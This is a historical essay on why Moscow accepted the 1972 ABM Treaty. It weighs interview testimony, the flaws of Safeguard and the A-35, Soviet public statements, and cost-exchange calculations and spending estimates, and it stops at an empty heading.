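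The Soviet government sometimes built a defense without much discussion of whether it was worth the money. General Igor Illarionov was a longtime aide to Dmitrii Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of defense industry. He recalled that in the early 1950s the directorate responsible for Moscow's first air-defense missiles could use any ministry's factories and take funds from any source. He said the system was very large and expensive, "but since we had no experience of this ..."

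Illarionov's account comes from an interview in Hines's thesis. Hines, a former US Army officer, had analyzed the Soviet military in Washington in the 1980s. From 1990 he held private discussions in Moscow with people who had helped make or carry out Soviet defense policy, returning to many of them over several years. They included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, as well as officers of the missile forces, directors of missile institutes and staff of the party's Central Committee. A Russian research institute conducted some of the interviews for him. As far as possible, he asked everyone the same questions, saw them separately and avoided telling one person what another had said.

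Hines concluded that Soviet nuclear force-building was "relatively unresponsive to U.S. actions and policy pronouncements." He found that the industrialists, meaning the ministers, managers and party officials who ran arms production, had more power than the officers, whereas American analysts had assumed that the Soviet armed forces decided what they needed and industry supplied it. The industrialists mainly wanted to keep the factories working. In one story, the director of a missile plant asked Ustinov to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them, but took them after the director replied, "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?"

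Brezhnev made this easier, because he disliked saying no to anyone. In July 1969, four months before SALT opened, he chaired a meeting of 50 to 60 officials near Yalta to choose a new ICBM. Chelomey offered a missile with six warheads. His rival Yangel offered one that had four warheads but was better able to survive an attack. Grechko and most of the officers wanted Chelomey's. Ustinov and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted Yangel's, because they thought the Soviet Union should be able to retaliate after an American strike. Brezhnev complained that the officials should have settled the matter beforehand, then approved both missiles. When an official brought the decision to Grechko's country house for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for several hours.

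This testimony may be unreliable for several reasons. Hines asked people about events from twenty or more years earlier, and he acknowledges that memory can be selective and self-serving. His witnesses sometimes disagreed about basic facts, such as whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed an automatic system for launching its missiles. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who supplied much of the evidence about the industrialists, insisted that the American MX missile dated from the 1960s, although the program began in the 1970s. Officers who had lost arguments to industry also had a motive to blame it. But several people from the industrial side, including Kataev, told much the same story.

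Burr and Savranskaya report that Hines also directed a version of the study for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, but left the company before it was finished. Andrew Marshall, the Defense Department official who sponsored it, was not entirely persuaded that the industrialists determined the size of Soviet forces.

If Hines is right, his finding weakens the fear explanation, which assumes that Soviet leaders changed their plans because of what the Americans were building. But his conclusion applies mostly to the quantity of weapons. He found that the Soviet Union usually followed the United States on quality, and he gives MIRVs as an example. Soviet leaders could therefore have ignored American restraint when deciding how many missiles to build and still have worried about American radars and computers.

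Missile defense also doesn't fit the industrialist explanation very well. Factories that made interceptors and radars also had workers to support, so the industrialists should have wanted a large ABM system. The missile builders may have had more influence. Ustinov, who oversaw missile production, chaired the group of senior officials that handled arms control in the early 1970s, which also included Grechko and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. A treaty that restricted interceptors but left the factories free to make new ICBMs with MIRVs would have been fairly easy for him to accept. This is an inference from the group's membership. Missile defense hardly comes up in Hines's interviews, whose index lists one page under its Russian abbreviation and 25 under Grechko.

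According to Hines, Grechko generally opposed arms control, probably because no agreement would give the Soviet Union enough of an advantage to make him feel safe against superior American technology. If so, fear of American technology could lead a Soviet leader to reject a treaty as well as to want one, which complicates the fear explanation.

The most direct testimony about missile defense comes from Georgii Kornienko, a former first deputy foreign minister. In a 1992 memoir written with Akhromeev, he said that Keldysh had stopped Soviet plans to compete with the United States in deploying a large-scale ABM system. According to Hines's summary, Kornienko thought Keldysh had done this almost single-handedly, through his influence on Brezhnev and Ustinov. Kornienko recalled that even between 1970 and 1972, Brezhnev "accepted as truth whatever Keldysh said."

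This strongly supports the view that domestic politics mattered, since another adviser might have told Brezhnev to go ahead. But it explains only why Brezhnev listened to Keldysh, not what Keldysh told him. According to Hines, Keldysh thought nuclear arms racing was wasteful, self-destructive and unrealistic. He may have thought that no country could build a working defense, or that the Americans could build one and the Soviet Union couldn't. Any surviving written record of his advice to Brezhnev might show which. Hines repeatedly tried and failed to get useful material from the Central Committee and Defense Ministry archives, and almost everything dated after 1963 was still closed when he finished in 1995.

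## Whether American missile defense was ahead, and whether Moscow thought so

Soviet leaders could have misjudged American missile defense, so how the two countries' systems compared is a separate question from how they thought the systems compared. Brezhnev and his colleagues relied on advisers who knew Soviet radars well but had to judge American ones from intelligence reports, the press and a few conversations. Those advisers might have overrated an American system that barely worked, or underrated one that was better than their own.

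### Radars, computers and interceptors

In the early 1960s the two countries were roughly level. Both the American Nike-Zeus and System A, the Soviet test complex in Kazakhstan, could follow only one target at a time. But System A was the first to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead in flight, and its interceptor used a conventional charge, which has to go off much closer to the target than a nuclear one.

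Kisunko, the chief designer, got the necessary accuracy by placing three radars at the corners of a triangle with sides about 150 kilometers long. Each radar measured its own distance to the warhead, with a typical error of five meters or less. Three distances from three known places fix a point in the sky, so the computer could locate the warhead much more precisely than from the direction of a single radar beam. But every warhead required three radars, so this kind of defense would need a great many of them to handle a large attack.

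American engineers avoided this problem by using phased-array radars, each of which could track many warheads. According to Spinardi's *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010), the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency had developed these radars. Safeguard inherited them from the earlier Nike-X program.

The Soviet Union also had large radars that could steer a beam without turning an antenna. Its Dnestr radars, around the edges of the country, watched for approaching missiles, and the Dunay radars near Moscow picked up targets for the A-35. Safeguard and the A-35 differed more in how they aimed their interceptors. One phased array at a Safeguard site aimed them at every target, while each A-35 launcher complex had its own aiming radars and dealt with one incoming missile.

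| | United States (Safeguard) | Soviet Union (A-35) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range detection | Perimeter acquisition radar | Dnestr and Dunay radars |
| Aiming | One phased array per site, many targets | Separate radars in each complex, one missile per complex |
| Interceptor for use above the atmosphere | Spartan | Galosh |
| Interceptor for use inside the atmosphere | Sprint | None |
| Interceptors planned | 384 at four silo sites, about 900 at all twelve sites | 128, of which Moscow built 64 |
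| State in May 1972 | No working site | First part on trial duty since September 1971 |

The computers are harder to compare. The M-40, which ran System A, was one of the fastest computers in the world at the time, at 40,000 simple operations a second. It had a memory of 4,096 words and controlled nearly the whole interception, although human operators first had to lock the radars onto the incoming missile and the interceptor.

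By 1970 computer speed alone was a poor basis for comparison, because the two countries gave their computers different jobs. The Moscow system divided the work among complexes that each handled one target, which simplified the calculations. Safeguard's computers had to direct a beam that switched between many objects, match each new signal to the right object, predict every object's path and assign interceptors. The Americans accepted a much harder computing problem so that their system could deal with many more warheads.

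The long-range interceptors were fairly similar. Galosh, like Spartan, was a large nuclear-armed missile for use above the atmosphere. But the Soviet Union had no short-range interceptor like Sprint in service. Moscow got one only with the A-35's successor, the A-135, which went on alert in 1995.

Without a short-range interceptor, the A-35 had to tell warheads from decoys while they were still in space, and a complex used against a decoy was wasted. Multiple warheads were an even bigger problem. The American Minuteman III carried three. If each warhead needed its own complex, three of these missiles would carry one more warhead than the A-35's eight complexes could engage.

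By 1970, the United States had the better design, but the Soviet Union had deployed more equipment. Safeguard's only site did not become operational until 1975. If the race was to deploy a defense first, the Soviet Union was ahead when it signed the treaty.

### Safeguard's weaknesses

A system could be better than the A-35 and still be a poor defense. Spinardi studied why Congress voted to close Safeguard almost as soon as it was operational. He found that long before the treaty, many people in the Nixon administration, the Army and the company building Safeguard doubted that it would work.

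Safeguard's main problem was that it used Sentinel's equipment for a harder job. One missile site radar at each site was enough against a few unsophisticated Chinese missiles, but not against a large attack on Minuteman silos, because the Soviet Union could aim its first warheads at the radar.

The Army wanted two of these radars at each site but didn't get them. The second would have been a spare. It would also have scanned the sky from a different place, so a single high-altitude nuclear explosion would have been less likely to black out radar coverage of the whole area.

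At the end of 1969 the Defense Department estimated that 200 to 300 of the roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads if four sites defended the silos with 120 Spartan and 264 Sprint interceptors. It expected an attack with 2,000 warheads to overwhelm the defense, although the interceptors would still use up 300 to 400 of the warheads. Laurence Lynn, who worked for Kissinger, suspected that far fewer than 2,000 would be enough. One Army analysis projected that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack.

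Defending cities was harder. The United States had about 200 major urban areas, too many to protect with Sprint, so the defense would have to rely on Spartan and tell warheads from decoys in space. The Defense Department estimated that all twelve sites could handle a total of about 100 warheads. It also conceded that Chinese decoys might one day make this kind of defense very difficult. Lynn pointed out that the Soviet Union was probably already testing decoys.

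In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, which was building Safeguard, warned the administration that the system would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. The interceptors, radars and software had apparently all done well in tests, but few people thought the tests captured what a large nuclear attack would be like. By January 1971 Kissinger was describing the administration as "justifying a missile defense which won't work."

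Some of this criticism was self-interested. The Army's missile-defense agency wanted money for a different system, built specially to protect silos. A paper that reached Kissinger in January 1970 warned that the Army was "vigorously poormouthing" Safeguard to promote the alternative. Bell Laboratories' criticism is more convincing, because the company was criticizing its own product and had told the government it wanted no more missile-defense contracts.

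Most of the critics objected to how the designers had combined the parts, not to the parts themselves. Senator John Sherman Cooper talked to scientists who supported missile defense for American silos. He told Nixon they thought Safeguard was ineffective but could be effective if engineers redesigned it and added many more radars and interceptors. The Defense Department also wanted to develop an improved Sprint with smaller, cheaper radars and computers.

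Soviet analysts could have followed much of this debate. Beginning in March 1969, scientists from outside the government testified to Congress about Safeguard, and many argued against it. Several had held senior posts in American missile-defense research. A Soviet reader who believed them would have had little reason to fear Safeguard itself, but might still have worried about what its engineers would build next.

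### What Americans thought Moscow believed

The clearest statements that Moscow felt it was behind come from Americans. The defense analysts Sidney Graybeal and Daniel Gouré wrote a paper on Soviet aims for the Center for Science and International Affairs' *U.S. Arms Control Objectives and the Implications for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1980), the proceedings of a Harvard symposium. They reported that most American specialists by then agreed that the Soviet Union had signed the treaty because it worried about an ABM "gap," not because it had accepted mutual vulnerability.

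Graybeal and Gouré write that the Soviet military realized in the late 1960s that Galosh would be almost useless against MIRVs. At about the same time, the United States decided to deploy Safeguard, and the Soviet missile force still had no significant MIRVs to overwhelm it. Soviet leaders therefore faced a rival that might soon be ahead in both attack and defense. Graybeal and Gouré add that a defense of Minuteman silos would have been especially unwelcome, because Soviet strategy relied on destroying American missiles before launch.

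They support this with Soviet articles and speeches, but their description of how Safeguard looked from Moscow is largely a reconstruction. They say that an enlarged Safeguard might have worked as a nationwide defense against the Soviet missiles of the time, "or so it might have seemed to Moscow." They also point out that the Soviet Union kept improving its air defenses, civil defense and ICBMs after 1972. This is reasonable evidence that Soviet leaders still wanted to limit the damage from a nuclear war, but not that they thought American interceptors were better than theirs.

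The US Army's missile-defense technology center sponsored the symposium, and many participants wanted a larger American program. The claim that Moscow signed the ABM Treaty because it was worried about American missile defense helped their case, although that doesn't make it wrong.

The symposium also produced a better argument that Moscow feared an American missile defense. Participants observed that Moscow's own defense, although never very effective, had strongly influenced American planning. They reasoned that an imperfect American defense might affect Soviet planning in the same way, since much of a defense's value comes from the other side planning as if it works.

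The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* includes an American record of three days of talks between American and Soviet scientists in Moscow in December 1967, which provides direct evidence of the American half of this comparison. George Rathjens, who had worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, told the Soviet side that the United States was putting multiple warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet missile defense, and conceded that it might be overreacting. He also mentioned the Tallinn line, a Soviet system that might have been meant to defend against bombers, missiles or both. Americans didn't understand the system, and he said that without clearer information the United States would probably react as if it were meant for both.

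American planners therefore took expensive steps against Soviet defenses even though they didn't think Soviet technology was superior, because they didn't want to risk being wrong. Soviet planners could have treated Safeguard the same way. If they did, their alarm about it would not prove that they expected to lose a race.

### What Soviet officials remembered

Two of the men in Hines's thesis, both recorded in 1993, talked about where Soviet technology trailed. Illarionov, Ustinov's aide, said the Soviet Union was "always behind the U.S. in the development of nuclear missiles," and gave this as the reason Soviet officials had never discussed a first strike. He was in a good position to know, but he was talking about offensive missiles and did not compare radars or interceptors.

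Kalashnikov, from the missile forces, said that the accuracy of American missiles doubled about every five years and that Soviet designers could not keep up. By his figures, a 1965 Minuteman could be expected to land within 2.1 kilometers of its target, and a 1970 model within 1.2. Soviet missiles were heavier than American ones partly because their materials and designs were less advanced.

Kalashnikov called command and communications the "Achilles' heel" of the Soviet forces in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The United States had a computerized network that could route messages around a damaged section within seconds, while the Soviet Union had a single military cable between Moscow and the Far East. He reported to the General Staff that the United States had eight fully protected command centers and the Soviet Union had none. He remembered that the report had a devastating effect.

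This is fairly good evidence that some senior Soviet officers knew they were behind in electronics and computing, which missile defense also needed. But it is only indirect evidence about missile defense itself, because a country with poor military telephone lines can still build a good radar, especially when the radar is a top priority.

Kalashnikov comes closest to discussing missile defense when he talks about early-warning radars. He wanted a more sophisticated warning system, but the Ministry of Radio Industry, which was responsible for it, resisted him. By his account, the argument changed when Pleshakov, a deputy minister and arms-control negotiator, said that the ministry's resistance had put the Soviet Union far behind the Americans and weakened its position in the talks.

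If Pleshakov said this before May 1972, it would directly support the fear explanation, because it would show a Soviet negotiator linking an American lead in radar to what Moscow could get from a treaty. But the date is uncertain. Kalashnikov remembered Pleshakov as a negotiator in Geneva, whereas the talks that produced the ABM Treaty took place in Helsinki and Vienna. Kalashnikov also went straight on to describe a commission of 1975, so the remark may well date from the later talks on offensive weapons. Hines couldn't identify Pleshakov. Early-warning radar is also useful to a country without interceptors, because it warns the leadership of an attack.

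Kalashnikov's view of interception doesn't fit the idea that Moscow signed because it feared losing a missile-defense race. While explaining why a nuclear war would have destroyed both countries, he said it was impossible "for either us or for the Americans to destroy warheads in flight." He readily admitted that the Americans were ahead in accuracy, materials and communications, but apparently saw no significant American advantage in missile defense.

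His remark also needs some caution, because he was a missile tester, not a designer of defenses, and was speaking long after the United States had closed Safeguard. He hadn't always thought interception was hopeless. After the 1975 commission, he led early work on SAMBO, a scheme to throw a sheet of fragments into the path of warheads 500 to 1,000 meters above a silo. It was an inexpensive way to counter the accuracy of American missiles, which he believed the Soviet Union couldn't match. He reasoned that warheads were becoming smaller and faster, so even simple debris could disable them. In April 1980 he took the idea to the Ministry of Defense, which eventually accepted it despite opposition from people who had a competing design.

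General Makhmut Gareev, a military theorist, also told Hines that the Soviet Union lacked the industrial base to match American precision weapons. He was talking about a later period and a different technology, so his statement isn't evidence about missile defense in 1972.

### What people in Moscow said before the treaty

Statements made before May 1972 are the best test of what Moscow thought, because hindsight couldn't have shaped them. In the early 1960s, Soviet officials boasted about their missile defenses. Graybeal and Gouré quote Defense Minister Rodion Malinovskii, who told a party congress in 1961 that the Soviet Union had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight. Khrushchev claimed that Soviet defenders could hit "a fly in space." The first edition of *Military Strategy*, an authoritative Soviet textbook edited by Marshal Vasilii Sokolovskii, made a similar claim in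 1962.

Soviet statements later became less confident. At the next party congress, in 1966, Malinovskii said that Soviet defenses could cope with some enemy missiles but not all of them. The 1968 edition of *Military Strategy* claimed that the Soviet Union had solved only some of the problems. Another Soviet writer, G. Gerasimov, argued that a missile defense was worth having only if it was 100 percent effective.

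This shift supports the claim that Soviet confidence in missile defense fell as the American missile force grew. The early boasts were propaganda, so the later statements may also reflect what Soviet engineers had known all along. None of these statements compares Soviet defenses with American ones, and neither country's system would meet Gerasimov's standard.

Andrei Sakharov, who had led the design of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the most famous Soviet scientist to oppose a missile-defense race. In July 1967, a few weeks after Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, he sent the Soviet leadership a nine-page letter, with two technical appendices, urging them to accept the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defenses. He also asked permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, which he hoped would help American scientists restrain the hawks in their own country.

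Sakharov thought a moratorium would benefit the Soviet Union because a race in this new technology would make nuclear war much more likely. In a letter to a newspaper, *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, his widow, Elena Bonner (1999), adds that he expected a moratorium to benefit the United States as well. He was willing to exempt small defenses that could stop one or a few missiles from an outlaw regime. The Central Committee refused to let him open a public discussion.

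These reasons would hold whichever country was ahead. They are close to the argument American scientists were making at the time, and Sakharov could read American journals at the secret laboratory where he worked. His exception for small defenses shows that he thought interception was possible but that a defense against a large attack was a bad idea.

Bonner doesn't mention any comparison of American and Soviet technical or economic strength, but her summary is only a few sentences long, and the letter or its appendices may contain one. Such a comparison would show what Sakharov told the leadership, but not whether the leadership agreed. In 1968 he repeated his call for a moratorium in an essay published in the West, and in June of that year Moscow agreed to talks. Bonner writes that no evidence has appeared that the essay influenced the decision.

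The Americans who met Soviet scientists for talks in Moscow in December 1967 included Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser, Jack Ruina, a former director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, and Kissinger, who was still outside government. Ruina told the Soviet side that the planned American system would have only a few radars and interceptors and would be no use against a Soviet attack. He said the United States was also researching a more complex system, with advanced radars and many more interceptors, but that he didn't expect even this to give a sure defense. Wiesner said that as an engineer he would much rather have the job of defeating a defense than of building one.

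Soviet scientists heard from people who had run American missile-defense research that missile defense did not work well enough. They also heard that a much bigger system might follow. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio specialist who later joined the Soviet delegation at SALT, asked whether the limited American system would stay limited. His question suggests he worried about the size of a future American defense, although he did not say that its technology was better. He also repeated the Soviet position that improving one's defenses was always right, so he had not accepted the American argument about stability.

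On the last day, Ruina asked directly which American technical developments worried the Soviet side. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa answered by talking about reliability, citing a large power failure in the eastern United States that he thought showed how easily a local failure could disrupt an advanced society. Later he complained about American bases around the Soviet Union. He didn't mention American radars, computers or interceptors. Another Soviet participant, Anatoly Blagonravov, had already said that no defense at the time was completely effective.

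Kapitsa's answer is only weak evidence against the fear explanation. Soviet scientists had good reason not to tell American visitors where their country was weak, and other people were listening from the back of the room. Sentinel had been public for only three months, and nobody in the room could have known about Safeguard. Soviet views may also have changed in the four and a half years before the treaty.

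A passage from *Military Thought*, the journal of the Soviet General Staff, comes closer to supporting the claim. Graybeal and Gouré quote its editor as saying that the nuclear balance could be upset if, for example, one side built "highly effective" missile defenses "while the other side lags considerably." He didn't say which side might lag, but he was writing for Soviet officers when the A-35 was in difficulty, and they could easily have assumed he meant their own.

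The editor evidently thought that an effective defense was possible and that falling behind would be dangerous. That fits a fear of losing a race better than a belief that missile defense was futile for everyone. But officers who wanted new radars also had good reason to warn about lagging, because it would help them argue for more spending on Soviet defenses. A single sentence about a hypothetical danger can't show that Brezhnev or his advisers on the treaty thought the Soviet Union was already behind.

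When the Supreme Soviet ratified the treaty in 1972, Defense Minister Grechko defended it by saying that it placed no limits on "research and experimental work" on protecting the country from nuclear missiles. He may have hoped that Soviet designers would catch up, or wanted to reassure officers and designers who disliked the treaty. He apparently did not think missile defense was permanently hopeless.

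## What a defensive race would have cost

Even with radars as good as the American ones, the Soviet Union would have had to keep buying interceptors as long as the United States kept adding warheads. Whether it could afford to would have depended on how much each side had to spend to keep up with the other.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. If it is above one, a defender who is only as rich as the attacker cannot keep up.

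Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the defender fires two interceptors at every warhead. The defender needs 200 interceptors. If the attacker then puts ten warheads on each of those missiles, the defender needs 2,000.

Prices turn this into a ratio:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors per warhead × warheads per missile × cost of an interceptor) ÷ cost of a missile

In an example with invented prices, a missile with one warhead costs $10 million and an interceptor costs $3 million, including its share of the radars and computers. If the defender needs two interceptors per warhead, stopping the missile costs $6 million, or 0.6 times the missile's price, so defense is cheaper. If the missile carries ten warheads and costs $15 million, the defender needs 20 interceptors, which cost $60 million, or four times the missile's price.

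An attacker who already owns the missiles does even better, because he pays only for the upgrade. He spends another $5 million per missile, and the defender has to spend another $54 million to keep up.

Decoys have a similar effect. If four decoys fly with each warhead and the defender can't tell them apart, he has five objects to shoot at and needs ten interceptors per warhead instead of two. Against 100 missiles with ten warheads each, he would need 10,000.

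All of this assumes that two interceptors per warhead are enough. If each has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. The table shows how many of 1,000 warheads would get through under different assumptions.

| Chance that one interceptor succeeds | Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
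| 70 percent | 2 | 2,000 | 90 |
| 70 percent | 4 | 4,000 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 50 percent | 7 | 7,000 | 8 |

Eight warheads could still destroy eight cities. The table also overstates how well the defense would work, because it treats each interceptor's success or failure as independent of the others'. If a nuclear explosion blinds a radar, every interceptor that depends on it fails at once, and firing more of them doesn't help.

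### One submarine against the defense of Moscow

The American Poseidon was a submarine-launched missile with MIRVs. Kitchen (1966), a State Department official who reviewed the Pentagon's plans, wrote that it could carry up to 14 warheads. The Navy usually loaded about ten, so a submarine with 16 missiles carried about 160.

Moscow's A-35 system had 64 interceptors. At two per warhead, the Soviet Union would have needed 320 to stop the missiles from one submarine. The 64 were enough for 32 warheads, roughly the load of three missiles. Even this overstates what the system could do, since each of its eight complexes was designed to deal with only one incoming missile at a time.

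The Moscow ABM system and the US Poseidon missile had surprisingly similar projected costs. In *Soviet Reactions to a US Decision to Deploy ABM Defenses* (1966), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Moscow system would cost the equivalent of at least $3 billion between 1962 and 1970, not counting research and development. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara asked for $3.2 billion for fiscal years 1968 to 1972 to finish developing Poseidon and deploy it. He planned to put it on 31 submarines, which would carry almost 5,000 warheads in total.

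The comparison makes Poseidon look cheaper than it was. The Navy was converting submarines it already had or had planned, and the $3.2 billion covers only five years. The CIA's estimate was also for a larger Moscow system than the one the Soviet Union eventually finished. But even if Poseidon had cost several times as much, its warheads would still have been far cheaper than Soviet interceptors.

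The United States would not have aimed every warhead at Moscow, and a Soviet first strike would have destroyed some of them. Kitchen reported an estimate that about 2,340 missile warheads would survive a surprise attack in 1972. The Soviet Union would have needed almost 4,700 interceptors to fire two at each. In practice it would have needed more, because interceptors near Leningrad could not have protected Kiev, and the United States could have chosen which city to concentrate on.

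### When defense is cheaper

The calculation above leaves out several things that help the defender. For example, if he has time to see whether his first interceptor has hit, he needs to fire a second only if the first misses. With interceptors that succeed 70 percent of the time, he would use an average of 1.3 per warhead instead of two.

The defender may also be protecting missile silos. A city is lost if one warhead gets through, whereas a country with 1,000 silos can lose most of them and still retaliate. According to the National Academies account, silos are also technically easier to defend, because each is a very small target and the defender can wait until the warheads are low in the atmosphere. The defender can also protect only some of the silos and keep secret which ones, so the attacker has to send extra warheads against all of them.

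In late 1966 McNamara's staff examined a Soviet attack heavier than American intelligence expected. McNamara reported in another draft memorandum to Johnson, on Nike-X, that by 1974 only 90 Minuteman missiles would survive such an attack without a defense, compared with 280 if the United States built a light one. The equipment added for the silos would cost about $660 million. These estimates were probably optimistic. McNamara noted that up to 90 fewer missiles might survive if the Soviet Union attacked the radars first, and the Army later projected much smaller savings for the first two Safeguard sites.

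By 1979 several participants in the symposium held by the Center for Science and International Affairs thought that cost-exchange ratios might now favor the defense. They argued for comparing the cost of adding to an existing defense with the cost of adding to an existing missile force. This makes a large difference because radars account for most of a defense's cost. In McNamara's plans, they made up nearly three quarters of the Defense Department's planned investment.

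The Moscow system was similar. McNamara estimated that it cost at least $15 million for each interceptor on a launcher. The average would fall to about $6 million if every launcher had two spare interceptors. By these figures, each spare would cost only about $1.5 million. But reloading a launcher took an estimated 10 to 30 minutes, so the spares might not have been ready until the attack was over. More interceptors were also of little use without more radars to guide them.

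The United States was therefore building the cheapest kind of defense, which the Soviet Union had no plans to build. MIRVs made it hopeless to defend Soviet cities at a reasonable price, but they didn't make every American defense a waste of money.

### What it would cost to overcome an American defense

The Soviet Union could respond to an American defense by buying enough missiles to get through it, instead of building a defense of its own. McNamara's staff calculated the cost of doing this with mobile ICBMs and found that it depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack.

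| American deaths that Soviet leaders thought would deter an attack | Soviet spending needed to offset $1 of American defense | Cost-exchange ratio for the American defense |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 | 4 |
| 33 million | $0.50 | 2 |
| 44 million | $1.00 | 1 |
| 55 million | $1.25 | 0.8 |
| 66 million | $1.67 | 0.6 |

Soviet leaders could restore their ability to kill 22 million Americans for a quarter of what the United States had spent on missile defense, but to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend more than the Americans.

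McNamara used this reasoning to argue against defending cities. He estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill 100 million Americans if the United States had no missile defense, and 10 million if it built a heavy one and the Soviet Union did not respond. If the Soviet Union responded with 650 mobile missiles, the number would rise to 75 million. He warned that small changes in the attack pattern or the size of the forces would greatly change these estimates.

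American officials were also unsure of the cost ratio. According to Kitchen, earlier studies had found that an American defense would cost two to ten times as much as the Soviet effort to overcome it. The 1966 studies found that the costs would be about equal, partly because analysts now assumed that the long-range interceptors would destroy more warheads. When the Senate debated Safeguard in 1969, many scientists returned to the older view that overcoming a defense would cost much less than building one.

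Mobile missiles were also an expensive way to respond. The CIA thought fitting better warheads and decoys to existing missiles might be the cheapest approach, although it carried some risk. The agency expected that the Soviet Union, if it decided soon, could start putting MIRVs on its large ICBMs at about the time an American defense became operational.

Until Soviet MIRVs were ready, however, the invented prices above give a ratio of 4 for a Soviet defense and 0.6 for an American one. This temporary gap gave the Soviet Union reason to think it would do worse than the United States in a race, not just that both would waste money.

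### Price estimates

Pentagon estimates from late 1966 were in the same range as the $15 billion to $20 billion that Foster had quoted to Dobrynin almost three years earlier.

In December 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start with a system that would protect 25 cities and perhaps extend it to 50. Cyrus Vance, McNamara's deputy, told President Johnson that it would cost $10 billion for 25 cities and $20 billion for 50. But according to *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Vance) to President Johnson*, he and McNamara expected the cost to reach $30 billion to $40 billion once the Pentagon had corrected faults and redesigned the system to deal with Soviet countermeasures.

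McNamara's own figures were similar:

| System | Estimated investment | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Light American defense, mainly against China | About $4 billion | McNamara |
| American defense with extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | McNamara |
| American defense with extra protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | McNamara |
| Defense of Moscow | At least $3 billion | CIA |
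| Full-scale Soviet defense | $20 billion to $25 billion | McNamara |

The American figures do not include research and development, or running costs of $200 million to $720 million a year. McNamara wrote that, if past experience was any guide, the estimates for the two larger systems were 50 to 100 percent too low. He also expected political pressure to extend the system, because people in undefended cities such as Tampa or Sacramento would ask why their taxes were protecting New York. He thought a defense against the Soviet Union would eventually cost about $40 billion over ten years.

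Cost estimates rose quickly. McNamara had estimated $4 billion for a light defense. Less than a year later, when he announced Sentinel in September 1967, Time's *Defense The Missing Card* put the cost at $1 billion a year for five or six years.

New technology could also make a system obsolete before it was finished. In 1959 the US Army proposed to deploy Nike-Zeus for $13 billion to $14 billion. McNamara wrote that if Eisenhower had agreed, the Army would have had to tear out most of the system almost before it became operational and replace it with Nike-X. The Soviet Union was taking this risk with the A-35, which used mechanically steered radars, a type the Americans had already abandoned for missile defense.

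The estimates for Moscow are less certain than the American ones because they rely on what intelligence analysts could see from outside. McNamara's $15 million per launcher comes to about $1.4 billion for the 96 launchers he expected, less than half the CIA's estimate of $3 billion over eight years. Some of the gap may be due to differences in what the estimates included. In *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy*, Helms (1967), then the director of the CIA, put investment in the Moscow system that year at 100 million rubles, or $165 million. This is also less than half the CIA's estimate, which averages $375 million a year.

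### How large was the bill for the Soviet economy?

A NATO paper put Soviet gross national product in 1967 at about 45 percent of the American figure, and the Soviet military effort, measured in American prices, at about 80 percent. If both countries had spent the same amount on missile defense, the burden on the Soviet economy would have been roughly twice as heavy.

The defense of Moscow was a small part of that burden. Helms's figure for 1967 equaled about half of one percent of the 21 billion to 23 billion rubles he expected the Soviet Union to spend on its armed forces, nuclear program and space program in 1968. The figure was also lower than Soviet investment in either the Tallinn missiles or interceptor aircraft.

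A nationwide defense would have been much more expensive. Kitchen described a very extensive Soviet ABM program that would cost $25 billion over five years, or $5 billion a year. Helms valued total Soviet military and space spending at about $60 billion a year, so the program would have added around 8 percent. If defense took 9 percent of Soviet GNP, as NATO estimated, the program would have taken less than 1 percent of GNP, or about 1.5 percent if its cost is doubled to allow for overruns.

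Kitchen also considered what would happen if the Soviet Union built this defense and spent another $5 billion to put MIRVs on 150 large missiles. Together these would cost $30 billion and require the Soviet Union to raise its spending on strategic forces by about 40 percent. By his account, American missiles and bombers could still kill about 35 percent of the Soviet population after absorbing a first strike.

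These calculations use dollars, which can be misleading because the Soviet government paid in rubles. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) explained that soldiers were cheap in the Soviet Union and sophisticated equipment was relatively expensive. A missile defense consists largely of sophisticated equipment, so it probably cost the Soviet Union more than a dollar estimate suggests.

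The CIA had also underestimated the cost of Soviet defense as a whole. In 1975 it believed that defense took less than 8 percent of Soviet GNP, but a Defense Department (1975) paper suggested that 10 to 20 percent was more likely. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to between 11 and 13 percent.

The change in rubles was just as large. *Soviet Defense Spending* gave the CIA's earlier estimate for 1974 as about 28 billion rubles, including space. After the revision, *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) gave 40 billion to 45 billion for 1970 and 52 billion to 57 billion for 1976.

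The CIA had concluded that the weapons it already knew about cost far more rubles than it had assumed, which meant that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. A nationwide ABM system would therefore have cost more rubles too. If defense took 12 percent of GNP, an 8 percent increase in the defense budget would have cost about one percent of GNP, slightly more than the older figures suggested.

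The revision makes it easier to believe that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid another expensive program. But it also means they had been carrying a much heavier burden than Americans realized and had not cut back. In the 1980s the CIA estimated the share at about 14 percent and thought it had been roughly constant since 1965.

### What Soviet leaders knew about the cost

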